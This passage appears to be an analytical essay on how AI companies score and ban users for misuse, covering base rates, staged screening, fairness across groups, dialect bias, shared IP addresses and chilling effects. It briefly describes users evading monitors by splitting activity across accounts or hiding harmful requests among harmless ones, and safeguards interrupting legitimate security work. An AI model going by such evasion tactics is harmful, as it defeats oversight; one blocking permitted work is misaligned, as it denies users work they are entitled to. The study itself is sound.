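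The argument for staged screening is strong. In the original example, one in 10,000 users is a misuser, compared with one in 112 of those the first test flags. Suppose the company gives the flagged accounts a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent. The second test flags 8,100 of the 9,000 misusers but only 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent users, so the positive predictive value rises from 0.9 to 45 per cent. However, the company now misses 1,900 misusers instead of 1,000.

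*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools for penetration testing, gives the rule for independent tests:

odds after both flags = odds before × (*s*₁/*q*₁) × (*s*₂/*q*₂)

Here the two ratios of 90 multiply the original odds by 8,100. But if both tests tend to be wrong in the same cases, the second adds much less, and if it always repeats the first, it adds nothing. In a simple version of this problem, the second test repeats the first test's result in some share of cases and gives an independent result in the rest.

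| Cases in which the second test repeats the first | Misusers flagged twice | Innocent users flagged twice | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,100 | 9,999 | 45% |
| 1% | 8,109 | 19,898 | 29% |
| 10% | 8,190 | 108,989 | 7% |
| 50% | 8,550 | 504,950 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% |

If the second test repeats the first test's result in only one case in ten, the company flags nearly 11 times as many innocent users as it would if the tests were independent.

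This is a serious problem for AI companies because their stages often read the same text. *Agentic Security* calls two prompts to one model "one detector with extra latency". A different and better model can correct mistakes that the first made by misreading the text. But if a user's questions about routers could come from either a student or an intruder, a second model gets the same ambiguous questions, and so does a human reviewer who sees only the log.

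A second test is much more independent of the first if it uses new information, such as a recruiter's job postings or a client's permission for a security test. A classifier's mistake about the text doesn't make either document less reliable. Such checks take more work than a second prompt, but the company needs them only for accounts the first test flagged.

Connections between people can also provide new information. In *Information Awareness*, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) simulated 1,000 groups of five people and made 2 per cent of the groups terrorist cells. Each person had four links, about half of them to members of the same group. A first test gave everyone a score, and a second averaged each person's score with those of the people linked to them. The second test was more accurate at every threshold. An innocent person with an unusually high score was mostly linked to people with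 low scores, so averaging lowered their score.

In another version, Jensen and colleagues collected links only around the 2 per cent of people with the highest first scores. They needed complete records for about a tenth of the people and still got moderately high accuracy. Staged screening can therefore reduce both the number of people a company examines closely and the number it wrongly suspects.

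Jensen and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their simulation, which assumed that the first test's errors were unrelated to who knew whom. In practice, linked people also resemble each other in innocent ways, so a test that wrongly flags one employee of a security firm may well flag her colleagues, whose scores would then seem to confirm hers. Terrorists could also avoid leaving links, and the method gives almost no help against someone who acts alone. It might work for fraud rings that share payment methods, but not for a lone user who plans violence. The simulated base rate of 2 per cent is also 200 times the rate in the example with 100 million accounts.

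### How sure a company needs to be

Whether a positive predictive value of 0.9 or 45 per cent is good enough depends on what the company does to flagged users and what happens if it does nothing. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is a misuser, C_FP the cost of acting against an innocent user, and C_FN the cost of failing to act against a misuser. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of *p*C_FN. Acting is cheaper when *p*C_FN is greater than (1 − *p*)C_FP, which means that the company should act when

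*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a misuser is as bad as acting against an innocent user, the company should act when the user is more likely than not to be a misuser. If it is nine times as bad, the company should act when that probability is above 10 per cent. With the score in the original example, banning everyone flagged makes sense only if missing a misuser is more than 111 times as bad as banning an innocent user.

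Wrongly banning a user does more harm than wrongly opening a review, so a ban should require a higher probability of misuse. Suppose that a wrongful review does 1 unit of harm, a wrongful ban does 100, and missing a misuser does 1,000. A review is then justified when the probability of misuse is above about 0.1 per cent, and a ban when it is above about 9 per cent. A flag that is right 0.9 per cent of the time therefore justifies a review but not a ban. Taipale similarly said that officials should use such results only as a reason to investigate and never as proof of guilt.

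Reviewing 1,008,900 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take about 168,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 90 people. Reviewers would also read the private conversations of nearly a million innocent users. A company that has time for only a tenth of those reviews should start with the highest scores, and should not ban the remaining accounts just because it couldn't review them.

If two independent tests raise the probability of misuse to 45 per cent, the same harm estimates justify a ban. The company would then ban 9,999 innocent users to stop 8,100 misusers. The formula allows this because it minimises total harm without accounting for who bears it. Anyone who thinks a company shouldn't punish users who are probably innocent, even when banning them reduces total harm, needs a separate minimum probability for bans.

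The formula also assumes that acting prevents the whole harm, but a banned user may open another account. If a ban prevents only a fraction *e* of the expected harm, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + *e*C_FN). With the values above, if a ban works one time in ten, the threshold rises from 9 to 50 per cent.

### Catastrophic harm

The threshold falls towards zero as the harm from missing a misuser grows. This is reasonable up to a point, since a company should investigate a possible bomber on weaker evidence than a possible spammer. But nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm from a catastrophe that an AI user might cause, so a company can justify almost any threshold by assuming the harm would be large enough. Jonas and Harper observed that people who expect another attack on the scale of 11 September may think it acceptable to investigate 1 per cent of the population.

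In the original example, about one unflagged account in 99,000 still belongs to a misuser. If missing a misuser is more than 99,000 times as bad as wrongly banning someone, the formula implies that the company should ban everyone, including unflagged users. The score then makes no difference to the decision, so that assumption can't justify using it.

A more careful estimate multiplies the harm by the chance it will happen and by the share of that chance a ban would remove. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as ten million wrongful bans, a typical misuser has one chance in 10,000 of causing it, and banning him would cut that chance by a tenth. Failing to ban him is then as bad as 100 wrongful bans, and the threshold for a ban is about 1 per cent. If any one of those guesses is ten times too low, the threshold should be 0.1 per cent, and if it is ten times too high, about 9 per cent. Since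 nobody knows any of these numbers to within a factor of ten, the estimate is too imprecise to determine whether to ban somebody whose risk is 0.9 per cent.

Wrongful bans can also contribute to catastrophes. A company that bans many people who ask about malware or dangerous viruses will ban some who defend hospitals and power grids, and some who work on vaccines. The National Research Council counted disproportionate responses to terrorism as a serious threat, alongside terrorism itself, and insisted that a programme meet a stricter test than "it's better than doing nothing". An AI company can often choose a response between banning a user and doing nothing. For instance, it could stop answering a user's questions about growing dangerous viruses while it checks where he works, but still help him with his tax return.

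## Calibration and error rates across groups of users

Some innocent users are much more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and a single false positive rate for the whole service hides this difference. Researchers have argued since 2016 about when such a difference is unfair, beginning with COMPAS, a risk tool that Northpointe sold to American courts.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score above 4 as a flag. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

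| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS flagged 45 per cent of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend, but 23 per cent of the white ones. It also missed 48 per cent of white reoffenders and 28 per cent of Black ones. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

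Northpointe rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, pointing to the last row of the table, where a flag is right about equally often for both groups. As Chouldechova (2017) recounts in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were also calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

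ProPublica and Northpointe both had their arithmetic right. They counted the same 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants, but ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 Black defendants who didn't reoffend, and Northpointe divided it by the 2,174 whom COMPAS had flagged. A judge looking at a flagged defendant needs Northpointe's figure, while ProPublica's matters to a defendant who isn't going to reoffend. ProPublica defended its analysis by arguing that the tool looks very different to people it has wrongly classed as future criminals.

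*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had assembled their data. The mistake raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36 to 45 per cent, which also distorted the predictive values. Correcting it hardly changed the false positive rates, so the disagreement remained.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the gap in false positive rates follows from the difference in base rates. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and a tool with sensitivity *s*. The tool correctly flags *Nps* people. If a share PPV of its flags is right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. Dividing the wrong flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) innocent people gives

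false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × *s*

If two groups have the same predictive value and sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With the base rates in the table, COMPAS would have wrongly flagged 42 per cent of innocent Black defendants and 26 per cent of innocent white defendants even if its overall predictive value (61 per cent) and overall sensitivity (63 per cent) had applied to both groups. The base rates account for most of the actual gap, and the tool's higher sensitivity for Black defendants accounts for the rest.

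The same thing happens with AI accounts. Suppose 2 per cent of the users who do security work are misusers, compared with 0.5 per cent of other users. Suppose also that, in each group, the score flags 80 per cent of the misusers and half of the users it flags are misusers.

| Per 100,000 accounts | Security users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 2,000 | 500 |
| Misusers flagged | 1,600 | 400 |
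| Innocent users flagged | 1,600 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 1.6% | 0.4% |

An innocent security user is four times as likely to be flagged as any other innocent user. When the base rate of misuse, *p*, is low, *p*/(1 − *p*) is close to *p*, so the ratio of false positive rates is close to the ratio of base rates. In Broward County the base rates differed by a factor of 1.3. Rates of AI misuse could easily differ between groups by a factor of ten or more, and the false positive rates would then differ by about the same factor.

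Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that doesn't depend on any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who truly belong to the target class have the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't belong to it have the same average score in both groups.

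A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have the same base rate. This can be shown in a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of misusers and *y* the average score of innocent users, the same in both groups. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, or *p*(1 − *x* + *y*) = *y*

If this holds for two different values of *p*, then *y* must be 0 and *x* must be 1. Every innocent user then scores 0 and every misuser scores 1, so the prediction is perfect.

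If the base rates are equal, a company can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, though that score would be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the conditions only if the situation is close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem applies equally to software and to human reviewers who estimate risk.

A company could settle for calibration and one equal error rate across groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that this is possible, but that no method does it better than randomising some of an existing tool's predictions. The company would be discarding information about some users to make that rate match across groups.

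### What a company should equalise

The case for equal error rates starts from the innocent user, who has done nothing to deserve a greater risk than another innocent user. Chouldechova calculates what the difference costs. If a flag raises the penalty from a minimum to a maximum, innocent members of the worse-off group receive an average extra penalty of

(maximum − minimum) × difference in false positive rates

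If a COMPAS flag added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who weren't going to reoffend would serve 78 more days on average than their white counterparts.

Equalising the rates also has drawbacks. In the AI example, the company could raise the threshold for security users until it flagged only 0.4 per cent of the innocent ones. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread for misusers and innocent users, sensitivity for the security group would fall from 80 to 63 per cent. Per 100,000 accounts, the company would spare about 1,200 innocent users and miss about 340 more misusers. It could instead match the rates by wrongly flagging more of the other users, but this would not help anyone.

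Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue for estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. If a 30 per cent risk justifies restricting a teacher's account, the same risk would seem to justify restricting a penetration tester's. A group's error rate depends on how risk is spread among all its members, including those far from the threshold, so it can differ between groups even when the company treats equally risky people alike. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) similarly argues that fairness depends on setting appropriate thresholds. Once a company has set them, calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a fair procedure.

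On this view a company should sometimes use group membership. ProPublica found that 61 per cent of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended, but only 48 per cent of the women, so the score overstated women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. Similarly, a company may overestimate a user's risk if it ignores his verified job as a penetration tester. A score can also reflect a characteristic that it leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that court tools omit race but typically include age, which is correlated with race in American criminal data.

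Calibration is also easy to abuse. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this abuse to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank's scores can be calibrated even though it refuses loans to people who would have repaid them. An AI company would do something similar if it scored every user by their country's average fraud rate and ignored the years of honest use it had on record for many of them.

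Corbett-Davies and Goel are right that equal false positive rates are a poor target when groups' true misuse rates differ. But their argument relies on accurate estimates of misuse, and an AI company's records of misuse depend partly on whose accounts it reviews most. If the company watches one group more closely, a score calibrated to those records would make extra wrongful flags in that group look justified.

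A company can also change what happens to flagged users without changing the error rates. Chouldechova's formula for harm multiplies the extra penalty for being flagged by the gap in false positive rates, so halving either one reduces the difference between groups by the same amount. Chouldechova notes that some court tools are used to direct help to high-risk people, who may even benefit from being flagged. An AI company has more options than a judge who must either detain or release someone. For example, it can ask a flagged penetration tester for proof of a client's permission before restricting anything.

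That check would also supply new information. If it raised the predictive value from 50 to 90 per cent while still catching the same misusers, the company would wrongly flag 178 of every 100,000 security users instead of 1,600, and 44 of every 100,000 other users instead of 400. Security users would still be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. For most AI accounts, raising the predictive value looks like a better use of effort than forcing the two rates to match.

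### The same request in another dialect

The classifier flags innocent security and biology professionals more often partly because misusers ask some of the same questions. For speakers of other dialects and languages, the extra flags may come from a flaw in the classifier. If it scores the same request differently when someone rephrases it in another dialect, differences in misuse can't explain the change in score.

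*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the early evidence of this problem, which came from tools for detecting offensive posts. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The human labels had the same bias, and people became significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect. Another team found that a widely used toxicity score rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because it treated the drag queens' joking insults as sincere.

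Recent tests show that the problem persists, but its direction depends on the classifier. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 4,616 image requests in five dialects of English, then ran the originals and the rewrites through safety filters. NSFW-T, an open filter, wrongly flagged 16 per cent of harmless requests in standard American English, 32 per cent in African American English and 44 per cent in Chicano English. It wrongly flagged about 16 per cent in Indian English and 8 per cent in Jamaican English.

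OpenAI's moderation tool erred in the opposite direction, catching 30 per cent of the harmful requests in standard English but about 25 per cent in Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues also added random typing errors that altered the standard requests about as much as the dialects did. The filters reacted differently to the errors than to the dialects, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the results. Training a filter on equal amounts of each dialect removed the difference. A company therefore has to test its own classifier, because it can't assume that a particular dialect will be disadvantaged or that the gap is permanent.

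Account scoring can widen such a gap. Suppose a company restricts users after three flags, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of messages in one dialect and 0.2 per cent in another. If errors are independent, an innocent user who sends 1,000 messages has an 8 per cent chance of reaching three flags in the first dialect and a 32 per cent chance in the second. A twofold difference in the error rate per message becomes a fourfold difference in the error rate per user.

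Some reported gaps come from the test and not from the classifier. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined a language model, GLM, that wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about other groups. When the test used the same sentences for every group and changed only the group's name, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 errors involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and the original test included such sentences only for certain groups. Some of the apparent bias against the group's name therefore came from the choice of sentences, but people who use a reclaimed slur every day will still have their messages flagged.

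False positive rates can also make a classifier look fair when it can't process a language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages on harmless text that resembled hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it, and on hateful text that contained no slurs or swearing. The table gives three of the results for Qwen3Guard 8B, a model that companies can use to screen requests.

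| Language | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% |

The model wrongly flagged Hindi texts least often, but it ranked hateful Hindi texts above harmless ones little better than chance. A version less than a tenth of the size did no worse in Hindi but much worse in English, so the gap between languages was wider in the larger model. The tests are deliberately hard, and the model's makers designed it to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, so the percentages don't carry over to real accounts. But the results show why a company needs to compare missed abuse as well as wrongful flags across languages. If its monitor misses scams written in Hindi, many of the victims will be Hindi speakers.

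### Second-language writing and AI detectors

Detectors of AI-written text also make errors that depend on writing style. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) presents a well-known 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly attributed to AI more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers. They made almost no such errors on essays by American 14-year-olds. The essays that every detector misclassified had especially predictable wording, which apparently led the detectors to label them as AI-written. Asking ChatGPT to make the vocabulary sound more native reduced the errors, so using AI could make a writer's work less likely to be flagged.

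Later results are less uniform. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. The false positive rates for manuscripts written before ChatGPT existed ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

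Park and colleagues also tested versions of the same manuscripts that native speakers had professionally edited. Editing cut one detector's false positive rate from 17 to 8 per cent and raised another's from 25 to 32 per cent. The authorship and content hadn't changed, so the detectors were reacting to style. These tools don't measure misuse, and their error rates don't show how often an AI company flags non-native speakers. But a classifier for malicious intent also relies only on the text, and it could misclassify a blunt request in a second language as hostile.

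### Shared addresses and locations

A user's network can count against him before he writes anything. Many security systems give each internet address a reputation, as though only one person or household used it. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed of the internet company Cloudflare explain that hundreds or thousands of one provider's customers may share an address without knowing it. Providers make customers share because the older type of address has run out. North American and European organisations got most of those addresses decades ago, so sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia.

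Giotsas and Fayed found that traffic from shared addresses was no more automated than other traffic. The median share of requests that Cloudflare classed as coming from bots was 4.8 per cent for shared addresses and 4.7 per cent for the rest, and the average was lower for shared addresses. Yet websites using Cloudflare limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often. This bias came from the websites' own rules rather than Cloudflare's bot detection, probably because the combined requests of many innocent people looked like an attack.

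An AI company that counted one user's misuse against a shared address would have the same difficulty. If one user in 10,000 is a misuser, someone who shares an address with three other people has a 0.03 per cent chance of sharing it with a misuser, while someone who shares it with 999 others has a 9.5 per cent chance. The second person is no more likely to be a misuser, but is about 300 times as likely to have someone else's misuse counted against them.

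Companies have reasons to look at such signals. Okta, which sells login security, describes a trade in discounted access to AI models that relies partly on fraudulent accounts. One AI video service received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 addresses, and Okta traced fraudulent registrations there to VPNs and other services that hide a user's location. Honest people also use VPNs, for privacy or because an employer requires it. VPN use is therefore reasonable grounds for a further check at sign-up, but weak evidence about a long-standing customer's intentions.

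Outsiders have documented Anthropic's use of location. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reported that since April 2026 Claude Code had been checking whether users with an active proxy had their computers set to a Chinese time zone. It also looked for connections to Chinese AI laboratories. The program passed on the result through barely visible changes to the instructions it sent to the model. it-daily reported that an Anthropic developer confirmed the check and said it was meant to prevent abuse and the copying of models. After users protested, Anthropic said it would remove the check.

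Anthropic can't use a time zone and a proxy to tell an engineer copying Claude for a Chinese laboratory from a visitor using his employer's network in Shanghai. The check is evidence that Anthropic collected a location signal, but not that the signal caused wrongful bans, because it is unclear how much the check affected decisions about individual accounts.

Country restrictions are a separate matter because they don't depend on a prediction. OpenAI's rules, as quoted by VPNLab.io in *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026), allow it to block people who use ChatGPT from unsupported countries, which include Russia and China. OpenAI would be applying this rule correctly if it banned someone in Moscow, but banning someone in Berlin because a VPN made him appear to be in Moscow would be a false positive.

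### The closures of November 2026

On 7 and 8 November 2026, many ChatGPT users complained online that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, listed the kinds of account that users said were hit hardest, including shared accounts, accounts with verified student status, and accounts from countries where subscriptions are cheap, such as Turkey, Egypt and the Philippines. One subscriber in OpenAI's access programme for security specialists suspected that logging in through VPN servers in different regions had caused the ban.

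None of this shows that OpenAI's systems penalised students, Egyptians or VPN users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) called the reports unverified, and 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't given a specific cause or the total number of bans. People who lose an account are much more likely to post about it than people who keep theirs. Some of the banned accounts may have broken rules. A subscription registered in Turkey may belong to a buyer elsewhere who wanted the lower price, so even a concentration of bans there wouldn't show how OpenAI treats people who live in Turkey.

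Heavy professional use raises similar questions. In *Possible False Positive Suspension Caused by Remote Work and Multi-Device Usage*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a software developer blames a suspension on using ChatGPT at home while also controlling an office computer remotely, which might have looked like two people sharing an account. This explanation is plausible, but the developer was guessing.

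Outsiders would need to know how many innocent users in each group OpenAI flagged, and how many it didn't, to test such suspicions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish false positive rates by country, language or profession. Even the companies would find some of those rates hard to calculate. Broward County's sheriff recorded every defendant's race, but an AI company often doesn't know a user's profession or native language unless the user mentions it.

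## How users change their behaviour when they are scored

An AI company's risk scores can affect the behaviour they predict, because users who learn that the company restricts or bans people can change what they do. A life insurer's table of death rates, by contrast, doesn't affect when its customers die. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, a paper on whether police should search people who fit a terrorist profile, calls such profiling a "dynamic" form of prediction, one that alters the behaviour of both people who fit the profile and people who don't.

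Scoring will deter some would-be misusers, but others will carry on with a different account, model or method, which is called displacement. Innocent users who worry about how the company will interpret their messages may also avoid certain subjects or leave.

Harcourt describes evidence that airport screening led to both deterrence and displacement. American airports began screening all passengers in 1973, and the economist William Landes estimated that this prevented 41 to 67 hijackings of flights from the United States. Later researchers confirmed that hijackings fell but found that kidnappings, assassinations and other attacks increased. One study found that these attacks rose proportionally more than hijackings fell. Displacement can still be an improvement if people switch to something less harmful.

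### When closer monitoring backfires

Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007) argues that profiling can increase crime even when the profile is accurate. If the police have limited time, watching one group more closely means watching everyone else less. The first group may then commit fewer crimes while other people commit more. For example, if tax officials concentrate on car dealers, bankers may realise that they are less likely to be audited and cheat a bit more.

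Suppose an AI company has 10,000 users who do security work and 90,000 who don't, and its staff can review 10,000 accounts a month. When they review 10 per cent of each group, 2 per cent of the security users and 0.5 per cent of the others are misusers. The company then moves 4,500 reviews from the other users to the security users. Misusers in the security group hardly respond, so their share falls only to 1.8 per cent. The other users now face less scrutiny, and the share of misusers among them rises to 0.6 per cent. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every misuser whose account they examine.

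| | Equal review rates | More reviews of security users |
|---|---|---|
| Security users reviewed | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Other users reviewed | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| Misusers among security users | 200 | 180 |
| Misusers among other users | 450 | 540 |
| All misusers | 650 | 720 |
| Misusers found | 65 | 126 |

The company finds almost twice as many misusers, but misuse has risen by 11 per cent. In *Harcourt contra divinationem*, a review of the book, Shalizi makes the same point about economists who recommend profiling because it makes more searches succeed, even though the purpose of a police department is to reduce crime.

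Let *b* be the number of percentage points by which a group's misuse rate falls for each extra percentage point of its accounts that the company reviews. If *b* is constant within each group, moving *m* reviews to the security users changes the number of misusers by

*m* × (*b* for other users − *b* for security users)

In the example, *b* is 0.02 for the other users and about 0.0044 for the security users, which gives the 70 extra misusers. The sizes of the groups cancel out, because a fixed number of reviews makes less difference to each member of a larger group. This offsets the larger size of the majority, which is Shalizi's reason for suggesting that profiling a minority can easily backfire.

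The formula also shows that Harcourt's condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If both groups' misuse rates respond equally in percentage terms, a small shift of reviews towards the security users reduces total misuse, because their rate is four times as high. The shift backfires only if their percentage response is less than a quarter of the other group's. Harcourt (2011), in *Minority Report*, concedes that nobody knows how different groups' responses compare. He guesses that groups with high rates of offending respond less, since whatever makes them offend more probably also makes them harder to deter. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that they respond less than a quarter as strongly.

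*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), a reply to the book, argues that profiling is always efficient if the authorities implement it properly. *Targeting the Majority* (2006) explains that the people on the verge of offending don't necessarily belong to the group that offends most on average. A company that wants to reduce misuse should therefore put extra reviews where they change behaviour most, which may not be where they find the most misusers. To do this, it would need to know how users respond to reviews, and there seem to be no public estimates of this for AI accounts.

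Harcourt's argument applies to AI accounts only if closer scrutiny of some users means less scrutiny of others. This is true of human review, but much less true of automated monitoring, since OpenAI scans every conversation. The users who receive less scrutiny must also notice, perhaps from online posts about who has lost an account, and enough of them must be willing to misuse the service once they feel safe. That seems more likely for spam and small frauds than for planned violence. Harcourt prefers random policing, and a company could adopt part of this approach by reserving some reviews for accounts chosen at random, so that no group could count on being ignored.

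### Other accounts and identity checks

A banned user can try to open another account, and determined users can divide their activity among several identities so that no single account shows the whole pattern. Scoring accounts then loses much of its advantage over judging single messages. Okta describes resellers that pass many customers' requests through a pool of accounts and may hide where the requests come from. A score for one of those accounts combines the behaviour of many unrelated customers, and banning it may only move them to another account in the pool.

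Identity checks let a company assess one person's accounts together and ban the person rather than just one account. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would verify some new accounts using a government-issued document and a live selfie, according to Okta. This makes a new identity harder to obtain, but it can't stop someone from using a stolen or borrowed account.

Much of the burden falls on innocent users. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product the engineer was responsible for. It found one, but Anthropic's safeguards then interrupted the work. To apply for an exemption from the safeguards, the engineer would have had to provide identification, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several working days, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer objected that criminals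 can use models without safeguards.

Other users have stronger reasons to stay anonymous. Someone asking about an abusive partner, or wondering whether to report an employer, may not want a passport linked to the conversation. A leak would also do more damage if it connected months of private messages to a verified name. Some people have no suitable identity document.

A company can reduce these drawbacks by asking for identification only when a user wants especially dangerous capabilities. It could also use an outside verifier that confirms a person has no banned account without passing on the person's name. Okta recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device. Passkeys don't require a passport and make it expensive to create accounts in bulk, but Okta acknowledges that they won't stop a determined individual.

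### Moving to open-weight models

A service can't use identity checks to track a user who leaves it for an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so people can run it on their own machines without an AI company monitoring them.

In July, Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported that some security researchers were abandoning restrictive American models for open ones, including Chinese models. Hugging Face investigated its break-in with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026). In August, Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026), a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, argued that restrictions on leading models were hampering the people who respond to attacks. It urged organisations to seek "operational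 sovereignty" so that their defensive AI could keep up with unrestricted attackers.

In November, after OpenAI banned the researcher who studied his own television, Koebler reported that other people who reverse-engineer devices were moving to models where they wouldn't risk losing an account. He expected this to put reverse engineering out of reach of many people who could benefit from it, since running a model locally is harder than using a chatbot. These reports show that some legitimate users have moved or want to, but not how many.

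How much harm a ban prevents depends partly on how good the alternatives are. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest commercial ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that researchers thought China's embrace of open-weight models was closing its gap in AI capability with the United States. That lag hardly matters to a scammer who wants persuasive emails, because older models can already write them. It matters more for an attack that only the newest models can help with, but even then a ban may only delay the attacker until open models catch up.

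Bans prevent less harm when users switch to other models, so a company should be more certain of misuse before it bans anyone. The company also loses sight of people who switch to local models, so it can no longer warn anybody about the dangerous ones.

### Innocent users who hold back

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of surveillance or punishment stops people from doing something lawful. The effect is hard to measure because researchers have to estimate what people would otherwise have said or read.

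Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for such an effect on Wikipedia after June 2013, when the press revealed mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He selected 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a government list for monitoring social media. He compared the articles' monthly views before and after the revelations, from January 2012 to August 2014. The average fell 19 per cent, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

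Penney also fitted separate trend lines to the periods before and after the revelations. He left out the article on Hamas because its traffic had jumped during two conflicts in Gaza. Views of the other 47 articles dropped by about 24 per cent immediately after the revelations. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month, but then fell by about 26,000 a month. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by 15 per cent but then kept growing, so only about nine percentage points of the immediate drop were specific to the terrorism articles. An earlier study that Penney cites, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms.

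The evidence supports a chilling effect, but its size is uncertain. Penney had no true control group, because the surveillance could affect every reader. He compared the 30 terrorism articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with articles about domestic security, after removing outliers from both groups. Page views fell by about 26 per cent in the first group and about 19 per cent in the second. The second drop wasn't statistically significant, but the two estimates are only seven percentage points apart. The evidence for a lasting effect also depends on excluding the Hamas article, because the downward trend disappears when its traffic is included. Page views also can't show who stopped reading or why.

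Penney's percentages can't be applied to chatbots, and nobody appears to have published a comparable study of people who know that an AI company monitors them. The effect could be larger than on Wikipedia, because chatbot users reveal more about themselves and can lose their accounts. It could also be smaller if users don't know about the monitoring or value the service too much to change their habits.

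Publicising the monitoring may deter people who intend harm, but it can also frighten other users. The loss could be serious even if few people hold back what they would otherwise tell a chatbot. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may stop mentioning them if he has heard that OpenAI reports users to the police. He would then miss a reply that might have directed him to help, and the company would miss a chance to notice if he became dangerous.

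### Accuracy after launch

Before launching a score, a company can run it silently and compare its results with careful reviews. This measures how well the score works on people who have no reason to respond to it. Monitoring tests can include some forms of evasion. Brown and colleagues, for example, simulated users hiding harmful requests among harmless ones. But such tests can't show how many real users will evade the score, give up or leave.

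Suppose a service has 100,000 users, including 600 careless misusers and 400 careful ones. Before launch, the score flags 95 per cent of the careless misusers, half of the careful ones and 1 per cent of innocent users. After launch, 500 of the careless misusers give up or lose their accounts for good. The careful ones stay but adapt, so the score flags only 10 per cent of them. Half of the innocent users it flags leave in frustration.

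| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Careless misusers flagged | 570 of 600 | 95 of 100 |
| Careful misusers flagged | 200 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Innocent users flagged | 990 of 99,000 | 495 of 98,505 |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 27% |
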